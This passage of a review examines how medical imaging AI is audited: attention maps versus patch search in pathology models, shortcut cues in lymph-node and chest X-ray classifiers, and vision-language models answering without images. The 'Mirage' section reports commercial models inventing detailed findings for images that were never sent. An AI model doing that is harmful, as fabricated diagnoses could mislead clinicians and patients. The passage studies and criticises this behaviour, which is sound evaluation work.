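Kaczmarzyk and colleagues measured how often attention misleads in ordinary models, which a test with a planted shortcut does not show. They used their models of survival in melanoma and breast cancer. They took the quarters of slides with the highest and lowest predicted risk, removed from each slide the 1 per cent of patches with the most attention, and recorded the change in predicted risk.

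| Slides | Number | High-attention tissue pushed against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, high risk | 67 | 45 per cent |
| Breast cancer, high risk | 256 | 40 per cent |
| Melanoma, low risk | 67 | 10 per cent |
| Breast cancer, low risk | 256 | 8 per cent |

The brightest tissue raised the risk only 55 to 60 per cent of the time in the high-risk slides, but it lowered the risk about 90 per cent of the time in the low-risk slides.

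One possible explanation for the difference is that these models give high attention to signs of a good prognosis, such as immune cells, wherever they occur. Those cells lower the predicted risk, so they support the prediction in a low-risk slide and count against it in a high-risk slide. The attention map would then have correctly marked tissue that mattered, and the mistake would be assuming that important tissue always supports the prediction.

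HIPPO's search selects patches by the direction of their effect, so all the patches it selected changed the prediction in the expected direction. On average, they had larger effects than the high-attention patches.

### Missed IDH mutations

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained models on 873 slides to detect mutations in the IDH gene, which help doctors predict the course of gliomas, a group of brain tumours. The models reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.89. The team then took 38 slides on which a model had missed a mutation and removed 20 per cent of the patches to see whether the prediction would become correct.

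Choosing the patches by attention corrected 16 per cent of the errors (about 6 of the 38), while choosing them with HIPPO's search corrected 76 per cent (about 29). (One figure caption gives the share removed by attention as 10 per cent, but the main text and the methods both give 20.) When the researchers repeated the test on a transformer, the search corrected 82 per cent of the errors and two kinds of attention map corrected 18 and 27 per cent. All three percentages are multiples of one-eleventh, so the sample may have been as small as 11 slides.

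The comparison favors HIPPO because it measures the predicted probability of a mutation, the same quantity HIPPO uses in its search, with the same model and slide. Removing the patches with the most attention can remove evidence for the mutation as well as evidence against it. In the three-patch example, removing the first patch alone raises the score to 2.5, but removing the first two leaves only the patch that scores −2.

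The 76 per cent therefore shows that the search is good at finding patches that change this model's output, but not that those patches caused the errors in any broader sense. A search through thousands of patches might also turn many correct negatives into false positives, and running it on slides without the mutation would show how often. Removing a random 20 per cent would show how many errors disappear by chance. Adding the selected patches to other slides would show whether they make the model miss mutations there too.

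The low figure for attention is more reliable. If the patches with the most attention had been the main reason for the missed mutations, removing them should have corrected more than 16 per cent of the errors. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also tested 25 slides with positive predictions, removing patches in batches of ten until the probability fell below 0.4. Reaching that threshold took significantly more patches when they were chosen by attention than when they were chosen by HIPPO. This comparison favours HIPPO for the same reason, but it confirms that ranking patches by attention does not rank them by their influence on the prediction.

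### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The agreement between the two methods gives attention maps some support. The median overlap between the patches chosen by attention and by HIPPO was 70 per cent, with a range of 28 to 93 per cent. Two random selections of 20 per cent would share only about 20 per cent of their patches, so attention was finding much of the tissue that mattered to the prediction.

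The patches that differ between the two selections can still change the prediction. On one slide, the selections overlapped by 89 per cent, yet removing HIPPO's raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing attention's raised it only to 0.30. On an average slide in this collection, which has 9,100 patches, the same overlap would leave about 200 patches that differ, so a pathologist comparing the two maps by eye might well consider them the same.

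Attention also requires far less computation. Searching for 20 per cent of the patches on an average slide, one at a time, takes about 15 million runs of the model, and few hospitals would do this for every slide.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues themselves provide the best case for using a map first. A model built on the encoder CTransPath had missed the metastasis on one lymph-node slide. Its attention was strongest in fatty tissue and rather weak in the tumour, which suggested that the fat was responsible. After pathologists checked the outline of the fat, the researchers removed the fat, and the model then detected the metastasis. The first patch in the three-patch example likewise takes attention away from the patch with the evidence.

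They next added the fat to the other 48 positive slides. It caused the CTransPath model to miss the metastasis on only one of them, and each of the four other models they report to miss it on one to five. The explanation therefore holds for the original slide, but this fat is not a general cause of missed metastases, and the attention map alone could not have established either point.

Maps pooled over many images can be more reliable than single maps. Arun and colleagues found that two networks of the same design, trained separately on pneumothorax, produced rather different maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the eight methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, compared with 0.98 for two U-Nets. Some of that difference may reflect the networks themselves, because two networks can learn different cues from the same data. When Achara and colleagues retrained their models from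 different random starting points, the correlations that OSCAR computes from averaged region ranks stayed much the same. They ran this check on photographs of faces, so it is only indirect evidence for medical images. Averaging also would not remove an error shared by all the maps OSCAR uses.

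## Does a high test score show that the model relies on the tumour? Lymph-node slides

The best lymph-node model that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues audited correctly classified all 129 slides in the CAMELYON16 test set. When the researchers deleted every patch that touched annotated tumour, the model still classified 13 of the 49 positive slides as positive. It also often missed a tiny piece of tumour that three models with lower test scores detected every time. How much these results count against the model depends on how accurate the tumour outlines are and which piece of tumour the researchers used.

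### Six models and their ordinary test scores

The team trained attention-based MIL models with six encoders: UNI, Virchow2, Phikon, REMEDIS, CTransPath and RetCCL. All six used the same patches, training slides and settings. For each encoder, the team trained five models from different random starting points, then audited the one with the highest balanced accuracy on the test set.

| Encoder | Balanced accuracy, mean of five runs | Balanced accuracy, audited run | Positive slides detected, of 49 | Normal slides called negative, of 80 |
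|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.982 | 1.000 | 49 | 80 |
| Virchow2 | 0.934 | 0.959 | 45 | 80 |
| Phikon | 0.907 | 0.955 | 47 | 76 |
| REMEDIS | 0.922 | 0.949 | 44 | 80 |
| CTransPath | 0.858 | 0.885 | 42 | 73 |
| RetCCL | 0.745 | 0.769 | 30 | 74 |

Choosing the best run on the test set makes its score somewhat optimistic, which partly explains UNI's perfect result. Auditing only one run per encoder is a bigger problem. Phikon's five runs varied a good deal in sensitivity (standard deviation 0.16), and another of them might have behaved differently in the tests below. Differences between the audited models may therefore come from the encoder or from chance variation between training runs.

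Of the 49 positive slides, 22 contain macrometastases, which are more than 2 millimetres across, and 27 contain only micrometastases, which usually measure between 0.2 and 2 millimetres. (One figure caption gives 29 micrometastases, but that would make 51 positive slides.)

### Deleting the tumour

Once the tumour is removed from a set of slides, a model that relies only on tumour should call them positive about as often as it does normal slides. The second column of this table therefore needs to be compared with the first.

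| Encoder | Specificity on normal slides | Specificity after removal of the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Phikon | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| RetCCL | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| CTransPath | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

For REMEDIS, the paper's text reports specificity only for slides that had contained macrometastases, where it was 0.77. That model had made no false alarms on the normal slides.

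CTransPath still called four slides positive, as expected from its usual false-alarm rate. The UNI model had no false alarms on the 80 normal slides but 13 on the 49 slides whose tumour had been removed. If those 13 errors had been distributed at random among all 129 slides, the chance that all of them would fall among the 49 would be about one in a million. Something that remained on those slides was therefore keeping UNI's predictions positive.

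RetCCL's 0.88 is misleadingly high because the model had already missed 19 of the 49 slides before the deletion. If the six slides that stayed positive were all among the 30 it originally detected, the deletion reversed 24 of 30 detections, or 80 per cent.

UNI's failures were concentrated in the slides with large metastases, where its specificity was 0.59. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues suspected that the model was responding to changes that a metastasis causes in nearby tissue, so they also deleted progressively wider margins around each outline. The counts below were calculated from their published proportions, and those for micrometastases by subtraction.

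| Margin also removed | Macrometastasis slides called negative, of 22 | Micrometastasis slides called negative, of 27 | All, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 23 | 36 (0.73) |
| 64 micrometres | 15 | 23 | 38 (0.78) |
| 128 micrometres | 16 | 23 | 39 (0.80) |
| 256 micrometres | 18 | 24 | 42 (0.86) |
| 1,024 micrometres | 19 | 24 | 43 (0.88) |

Removing the widest margin turned seven of the 13 slides negative, and six of those seven had contained macrometastases. This fits the researchers' explanation, but a one-millimetre margin around a large tumour contains a lot of tissue. Deleting the same amount elsewhere on the slide would have shown how much of the change came from losing tissue alone.

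The other six slides stayed positive without the margin, so nearby tissue cannot explain them unless the changes extend further than a millimetre. Wider margins also made no difference to the REMEDIS model, so its false alarms on former macrometastasis slides need another explanation. Specificity rose only with the widest margin for Phikon and CTransPath, and only with the first 64 micrometres for Virchow2.

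### Rings of tissue without tumour

If tissue around the tumour can keep a prediction positive, it might also make the prediction for a normal slide positive. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested this with the UNI and Phikon models. They took rings of tissue around each of the 49 outlined tumours, left out any patch that touched the outline, and added each ring to all 80 normal slides. A ring counted as sufficient if the model's average score over the 80 slides was positive.

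| Ring of tissue | Sufficient for UNI, of 49 | Sufficient for Phikon, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 micrometres wide, starting at the outline | 10 | 5 |
| 1,024 micrometres wide, starting 256 micrometres outside it | 7 | 5 |
| 64 micrometres wide, starting 256 micrometres outside it | 5 | 3 |

The narrowest ring is 64 micrometres wide, or half a patch, but the researchers added every patch that crossed it, so the added strip was wider than that. The result is still striking for the UNI model, which had classified all 80 host slides as negative. Rings from five patients' slides were enough to change its average prediction, even though they contained no tumour according to the pathologists' outlines.

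Testing tissue from the same positive slides but far from the tumour would be a useful control. The UNI model still classified six slides as positive after a millimetre of margin was removed, so distant tissue from some of them might also have triggered a positive prediction. If so, the cue would be a property of those slides in general, not of the tumour's surroundings. Whether tissue that has reacted to the tumour is a fair basis for a diagnosis is a separate question, since such tissue may be a genuine sign of disease.

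### How good are the outlines?

All of these tests depend on the outlines containing all the tumour. If any tumour cells lie outside them, the model is right to call the slide positive after the deletion. A very sensitive model would then look worse than a poor one, because it would find the remaining tumour cells.

Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, rechecked all 1,399 slides of CAMELYON16 and its successor CAMELYON17. They report that many of the tumour outlines were inaccurate and that some positive slides had no outline. After correcting the labels and removing 49 slides that were blurred, badly stained, ambiguous or altered by treatment, they kept 386 of the 399 CAMELYON16 slides. They don't say how many of the faulty outlines were in the 49 positive slides of the CAMELYON16 test set.

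If the outlines were too tight and missed some tumour cells, the pattern would look much the same as a response to surrounding tissue. Widening the deletion by 64 or 128 micrometres would remove those cells, and deleting only the outlined area would leave more of them behind in large tumours, which have longer borders. Tight outlines are less likely to explain the results for rings that started 256 micrometres outside the outline, though a separate, overlooked cluster of tumour cells could lie that far out. The differences between models don't distinguish the two explanations either, because a weaker model may fail to detect the same leftover cells.

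Repeating the UNI tests with the corrected outlines would be inexpensive because the slides and model code are public. Even having a pathologist review the 13 slides would help a great deal, especially the six that stayed positive to the end.

### Tumour without other tissue, and tumour in normal slides

This problem affects the sufficiency tests less, because the outlines they use must contain tumour but need not contain all of it. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues ran these tests on the tumour alone and on each tumour added to each normal slide.

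| Encoder | Sensitivity, whole slides | Sensitivity, tumour only | Sensitivity, tumour in normal slides | The same, micrometastases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| REMEDIS | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CTransPath | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| RetCCL | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

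The 0.93 for CTransPath is probably a misprint. It would mean that the model detected small metastases better than large ones, yet all 22 macrometastases had a positive average score. If the model detected nearly all the large ones, its overall 0.90 implies about 0.82 for the small ones, which fits the researchers' count of 22 out of 27 micrometastases with a positive average score.

Removing the healthy tissue improved detection for five of the six models. RetCCL's detections rose from 30 slides to 40. It detected nine of the 27 micrometastases on the whole slides and 18 when only the tumour tissue remained. Healthy tissue was therefore causing some of its misses, as one would expect when a model's attention is divided between a small tumour and thousands of other patches.

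UNI was the exception. On one slide with a micrometastasis, it gave a positive prediction for the whole slide but a negative one for the tumour alone. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the surrounding tissue was solely responsible for the positive prediction. This is right if the slide also stayed positive with the tumour removed. Otherwise, the prediction depended on both the tumour and the surrounding tissue.

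The UNI model did fairly well overall on the two kinds of test. Tumour alone was enough for a positive prediction on 48 of 49 slides, and removing it reversed the prediction on 36. So on most of the other 13 slides, either the tumour or the remaining tissue was enough on its own. An ordinary test set can't distinguish such a model from one that uses only tumour, because the two kinds of evidence nearly always occur together.

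### A single patch of tumour

To test very small lesions, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took one patch, 128 micrometres wide, from inside a macrometastasis and added it to each of the 80 normal slides. They also removed the original tumour from the positive slides and then added the patch to them.

| Encoder | Missed in normal slides, of 80 | Missed in tumour-removed slides, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 33 (41 per cent) | 25 (51 per cent) |
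| CTransPath | 28 (35 per cent) | 32 (65 per cent) |
| Virchow2 | 24 (30 per cent) | 18 (37 per cent) |
| Phikon, REMEDIS, RetCCL | 0 | 0 |

(The methods section says that the second test left out the slide the patch came from, which would make 48, but the published percentages fit 49.)

UNI's result in the second column is worse than it appears, because the model had already classified 13 of those slides as positive without any annotated tumour. If those 13 stayed positive, the added patch turned only 11 of the other 36 positive, or 31 per cent.

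The results with a single tumour patch probably don't show how well the models find tiny tumours in general. The model with a perfect test score was one of the worst at detecting this patch, while RetCCL, which missed 19 of the 49 real metastases, was one of the best and never missed it. But when the researchers added whole micrometastases to normal slides, the RetCCL model detected only 40 per cent of the combinations. Most of these micrometastases were much larger than the single patch, since three-quarters of the positive slides had at least 18 patches with tumour. Most likely, three of the encoders happen to represent this patch as obvious tumour, and the other three less so.

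Tests with other patches support that reading. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues put tumour patches back into tumour-removed slides one at a time and found that some were enough for a positive prediction but many were not. They then added increasing numbers of randomly chosen tumour patches, from one to 64. In every model, sensitivity rose with the amount of tumour, and in most it levelled off at about 16 patches, or 0.26 square millimetres. UNI was the most sensitive of the six models and RetCCL the least, roughly in line with their ordinary scores.

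The single patch is therefore good evidence that the UNI, CTransPath and Virchow2 models can miss a very small piece of tumour, but it is weak evidence about which model is best for small lesions. All 80 host slides contained the same patch, so they show how the result varies with the healthy tissue but not with the tumour. The healthy tissue does matter, since the UNI model detected the patch in 47 slides and missed it in 33. Sorting those slides by their number of patches would show whether the model missed the tumour because there were too many other patches.

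### Is one patch a metastasis?

Under the usual staging rules for breast cancer, a micrometastasis is larger than 0.2 millimetres or contains more than 200 tumour cells. Smaller deposits count as isolated tumour cells, and a node with only these cells is staged as negative. The patch is only 0.18 millimetres along its diagonal, so a tumour deposit confined to one patch would normally count as isolated tumour cells. Missing it is a less serious error than missing a micrometastasis, although a pathologist would still want to know about the cells.

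The models also had few examples of this kind to learn from. In their revised labels, Ling and colleagues classed only eight of the 386 CAMELYON16 slides as isolated tumour cells. A patch from the middle of a large metastasis may also be a poor match for such cells, because a real deposit that small would often share its patch with lymphocytes.

Ling and colleagues provide separate evidence on tiny deposits. They trained 12 kinds of MIL model with six encoders to sort 1,350 slides into negative, isolated tumour cells, micrometastasis and macrometastasis. The two models whose errors they show in detail did fairly well on three of the classes and poorly on isolated tumour cells. This doesn't show that the models failed to detect the tumour cells. The class had only 54 slides, compared with 871 negative ones, and labelling one of them a micrometastasis counted as an error. The tumour classes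 also differ mainly in tumour size, which a model that averages patches is poorly suited to measuring.

### The largest tumour a model can miss

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched for the largest area of tumour that a model would miss. In some cases, they could add as much as 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, or about 92 patches, before the prediction turned positive. In two examples, the UNI model missed tumour areas of about 1 square millimetre. Some of the patches that had little effect contained fat cells beside the tumour, but most looked much like the patches that triggered a positive prediction.

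This is nearly six times the area at which sensitivity levelled off with randomly chosen patches, because the search deliberately leaves out every patch the model would recognise. A real tumour of 1.5 square millimetres is a connected piece of tissue and would probably include some of those patches, so the search result is a worst case. It still shows that the model fails to recognise a considerable amount of tissue that pathologists have marked as tumour, and a developer could collect more training examples of that kind of tissue.

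### Fat from one slide

Healthy tissue also affected the result for the metastasis that CTransPath missed until the researchers removed fat. When they added the same fat to the 48 other positive slides, some detections turned into misses: two each for UNI and REMEDIS, one each for Phikon and CTransPath, and five for RetCCL. The researchers give no figure for Virchow2.

The five reversals for RetCCL are the most notable because that model had detected tumour on only about 30 slides, so the fat reversed roughly one detection in six. For UNI, the fat reversed two of 48. But RetCCL also missed many small metastases among ordinary healthy tissue, and the same amount of muscle or normal lymph node might have reversed as many detections. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of fat from the effect of extra tissue. All the fat also came from one slide, with one hospital's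 staining.

The evidence is better for the original slide. The researchers made sure that they removed no tumour with the fat, and the model's attention moved to the tumour afterwards. The evidence would have been complete if they had also tested removing an equal area of other tissue.

### Tests on newer encoders

The lymph-node audit is a preprint, last revised in December 2025. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues presented an earlier version as a workshop poster at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The audit's results come from one dataset, and newer encoders have since succeeded UNI and the four older ones.

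In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) inserted and deleted lesions in a similar way with four encoders: Virchow2, H-optimus-1, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath. Their slides show breast tissue, so the study extends the lymph-node audit to another task rather than replicating it. Its design is stronger in one respect, because the researchers wrote down their main hypotheses before they had the results and accepted a hypothesis only if it held for at least three of the four encoders.

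The models had to distinguish seven diagnoses on 547 slides from BRACS, a public collection. The difficult diagnoses are atypical lesions, such as atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), an abnormal growth in the milk ducts that can closely resemble early cancer. When the researchers grouped the diagnoses into benign, atypical and malignant, the average AUC was 0.86 to 0.88. But the F1 score for atypical slides, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was only 0.40 to 0.43. Unlike the UNI model's problems on lymph nodes, this weakness shows up in an ordinary test when each class is scored separately.

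Deleting the lesion that gave a slide its label lowered the models' output for ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the ducts, but not for the two atypical diagnoses. This suggests that the models were not using the atypical lesions to recognise atypical slides. However, the BRACS outlines mark representative regions rather than every lesion, so an unmarked area of atypical ductal hyperplasia could have kept the output high, just as an overlooked metastasis could in a lymph node.

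The insertion test avoids that difficulty. When Hernandez and colleagues added eight ADH regions to benign slides, the predicted probability of malignancy rose by 0.20 and that of atypia by only 0.06. The models responded to the lesion but mostly scored it as cancer. One possible cause is that each slide was labelled only with its most severe diagnosis. Only 39 per cent of the slides with outlined ADH were labelled as ADH, so much of the ADH in the training data was labelled as something more severe. The researchers tested this by removing 75 malignant slides that also contained atypical lesions and retraining the models. The effect was no weaker, which counts against this explanation.

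The type of slide the ADH came from mattered more. An ADH region from a slide with invasive cancer raised the probability of malignancy by 0.030 to 0.071, depending on the encoder, while one from a slide labelled ADH raised it by 0.005 to 0.009. Two ADH regions can therefore have very different effects, which is another reason not to base a conclusion on a single patch or slide.

Small lesions had less influence here too. The effect of adding flat epithelial atypia, the other atypical diagnosis, shrank as the amount of benign tissue on the slide grew. But showing the models only the lesion helped much less than it had helped RetCCL with micrometastases. It made benign and atypical slides easier to tell apart but did not improve the three finer distinctions that involve atypia. All four encoders also failed on the same 40 per cent of atypical slides, compared with 6 per cent of benign and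 12 per cent of malignant slides. Switching to another of these encoders, or combining all four, would not correct most of those errors.

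## Does a high test score show that the model relies on the disease? Chest X-rays and models that answer without an image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest radiographs. They often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. In an audit first published with Janizek and Lee in 2021, DeGrave found that such models scored very well on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the models relied on text markers, arrows and the position of the patients' shoulders. The marker swaps confirmed that the markers changed the score. Developers of these detectors had published only one to three heatmaps each, too few to reveal a pattern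 across a dataset.

Mixing collections in this way is an obvious flaw, but more ordinary training data can also contain cues outside the diseased area. One way to look for them is to hide that area and see how much of the score remains.

### Chest radiographs without lungs

Sourget and colleagues ran this test on PadChest, a public collection of chest radiographs, for five findings: enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Even with a rectangle around both lungs hidden in training and testing, the models reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion. The lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia.

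Those models show that cues were available outside the lungs. To test whether their model trained on full images used these cues, the researchers gave it masked images.

| Test images | AUC for effusion, model trained on full images |
|---|---|
| Lungs hidden along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The model did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Sourget and colleagues see this as a sign of shortcuts, but anatomy could also explain it. An effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a tight lung outline may cut the fluid out of the lungs-only image and leave it visible in the image without lungs. That would account for all three values. It is a weaker explanation for the models trained with the whole rectangle hidden, and it does not apply to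 pneumonia, which affects the lung tissue itself.

The radiology resident's readings support the researchers' view. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, and the resident identified two, both in images where only the area inside the lungs' exact outline was hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible under that mask. However, the missing lungs don't fully explain the low count, since the resident found the full images difficult too. Part of the difficulty was that nobody had told him whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

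SHAP maps showed one understandable cue, pacemakers, which the model used along with the heart itself when predicting an enlarged heart. On images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge of the film, and the researchers could see no reason for the model to use them.

Sourget and colleagues also compared the features that the full-image model computed for each version of an image. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.90 between full images and images without lungs, and 0.76 between full images and lungs alone. The retinal photographs showed the same pattern, with 0.97 without the optic disc and 0.69 for the disc alone, although models trained on the disc alone had a much higher AUC than models trained without it. They suggest that the similarity may reflect how many pixels two versions share, so it is poor evidence about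 whether the lungs, or any other region, determine the prediction.

The retinal models performed close to chance once the optic disc was removed, as models without shortcuts should. However, SHAP still highlighted the border of the eye, where each of the three cameras leaves different traces, including printed text from one camera. The retinal dataset is also about seventy times smaller than the radiograph dataset, so its models had less opportunity to learn faint cues.

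Shortcuts specific to PadChest should fail on other datasets, so the researchers tested the models on 22,004 radiographs from ChestX-ray14. Models trained on images with the lung rectangle masked out had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, while models trained on full images had 0.56 to 0.72. Models trained only on the lungs also fell, to between 0.53 and 0.60. The researchers can't tell from these results whether the masked-image models did poorly because they lost a shortcut or because the format changed, since every test image was a full one, which those models had never seen.

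Other studies suggest that tissue just outside the lungs is useful. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), masks that extended 15 pixels beyond the lung outline lowered the F1 score of both networks tested. Extending the masks to 50 pixels recovered part of the loss. With the 50-pixel margin, the AUC of one network, a ResNet50, did not differ significantly from its AUC on full images.

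*RoentMod* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, in which a generative model adds a disease to a normal radiograph. Every classifier tested also changed its scores for other diseases. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. Not all of these changes are proof of shortcuts, because some of the findings occur together in patients and a generator may alter more than its user requested.

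### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Vision-language models, which join a language model to an image encoder, receive a question along with the image, so they can also take cues from the question's wording. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept each question fixed and changed only the radiograph. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions to test eight systems: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier built on RAD-DINO that received only the image.

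The main test replaced a radiograph with one from another patient, who had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. A perfect reader would always keep a correct answer when the label was the same and always change it when the label was the opposite. The table includes every model except the weaker of the two text-only models.

| System | Accuracy, per cent | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
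|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

(The RAD-DINO figure covers only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present.)

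LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Both scored lower than a text-only model that never received a radiograph. On the 452 questions in which the finding was always present, the text-only model reached 91.8 per cent because it nearly always answered "yes". It scored 4.5 points more than Gemma on the questions both answered. Its balanced accuracy on the questions about findings was only 49.4 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about CheXpert images.

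For the remaining models, about half of the correct answers stayed the same when the radiograph was swapped for one with the opposite label, but the models may have misread some of the new images rather than ignored them. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the rate of changed answers after opposite-label swaps, minus the rate after same-label swaps, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement radiographs. A model that always uses the image but reads it badly therefore also gets a low value. A swap also replaces the chest drains, lettering and scanner along with the disease, so it can show that a model uses the image but not which part it uses.

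To test that, the researchers blacked out either the region a radiologist had marked or a region of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest.

| System | Correct answers changed, marked region hidden | Correct answers changed, other region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 per cent | 15.3 per cent |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
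| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

The RAD-DINO classifier followed the swapped labels best but hardly depended on the marked region. The mask covered only one region even in patients who had several, but the figure was still only 7.4 per cent among patients with a single region. Either the disease was visible outside the marked region, or the classifier used something else that accompanies the disease. The models' stated confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on the marked region, so it could not be used to identify them.

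Two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50 to 73 per cent for the models. The images therefore contained much more information than the models used.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image entirely. They sent leading commercial models 200 questions in 20 categories, asking, for example, what type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* puts the number of models at 12. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

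All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts commonly do, raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with microscopic detail that suited the tissue. The models noticed the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces, but adding a line that said there was one attachment largely eliminated this improvement.

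The researchers tested only Gemini-3-Pro to see which diagnoses it favoured without an image. They asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image, each time falsely stating that an image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image fails to upload in a hospital's software, such a reply could start an urgent and needless investigation.

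The team then calculated a "mirage score", which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones at the upper end. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, had already reported that leading models often answer medical questions correctly after the images are removed.

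This ratio exaggerates the effect, because a model that guesses at random also keeps some accuracy. If c is the accuracy from guessing, A₀ the accuracy without images and A₁ the accuracy with them, a fairer figure is

share kept = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate this for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions. Each question has five options, so c is 20 per cent.

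| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 per cent | 49.2 per cent | 75 per cent | 64 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 per cent | 43.9 per cent | 67 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 per cent | 37.9 per cent | 49 per cent | 31 per cent |

On this benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro had the best score with images and the worst without them, so it also gained the most from the images. Its gain of 39.9 points is larger than its accuracy without images. The same is true on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions. These figures conflict with the preprint's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. Separate runs may explain the discrepancy.

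ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs. Researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of its questions and answers. On the held-out test, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent. Many of the answers can therefore be predicted from the text alone. The larger models may not have exploited the same patterns, though, since they had not trained on this set in the same way.

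### How a question gives away its answer

A question about where a mass lies already implies that there is a mass. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that people tend to ask about an image because something is visible in it. A model that answers as if it could see the missing image will therefore lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues add that the answer can be revealed by implausible wrong options and by patterns left by the language models that write many benchmark questions. Some of the text is legitimate evidence, such as a case history, which also helps a doctor narrow the diagnosis.

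Training reinforces the habit. The most that an image can contribute is the uncertainty about the answer A that it removes once the question Q is known:

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V)

where V is the image. Suppose 90 per cent of the questions about effusions have the answer "yes". The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly divided. Even if the image settles every case, using it lowers the loss by less than half as much as it would in the balanced set, and a model that ignores it is still right 90 per cent of the time. More data of the same kind do not change this.

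*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that providing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. For 46.1 per cent of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. However, with five attempts per question, luck alone would produce many such successes.

Careful benchmark design can remove much of the problem. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain MRI questions, balanced the yes and no answers, evened out the positions of the correct options and removed heavily skewed question templates. Text-only accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent, 5.1 points above random guessing. The paper reports a gap of 24.2 points for a benchmark drawn from medical textbooks. Text-only accuracy was also close to random on *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which covers CT and MRI. The remaining accuracy came largely from default answers. MedGemma-4B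 almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it was right on normal scans and wrong on nearly all the others.

GPT-5.1's accuracy without images fell on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as though it had an image. Whatever the reason, benchmark designers who screen out guessable questions by explicitly asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

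### Newer models and the patient's description

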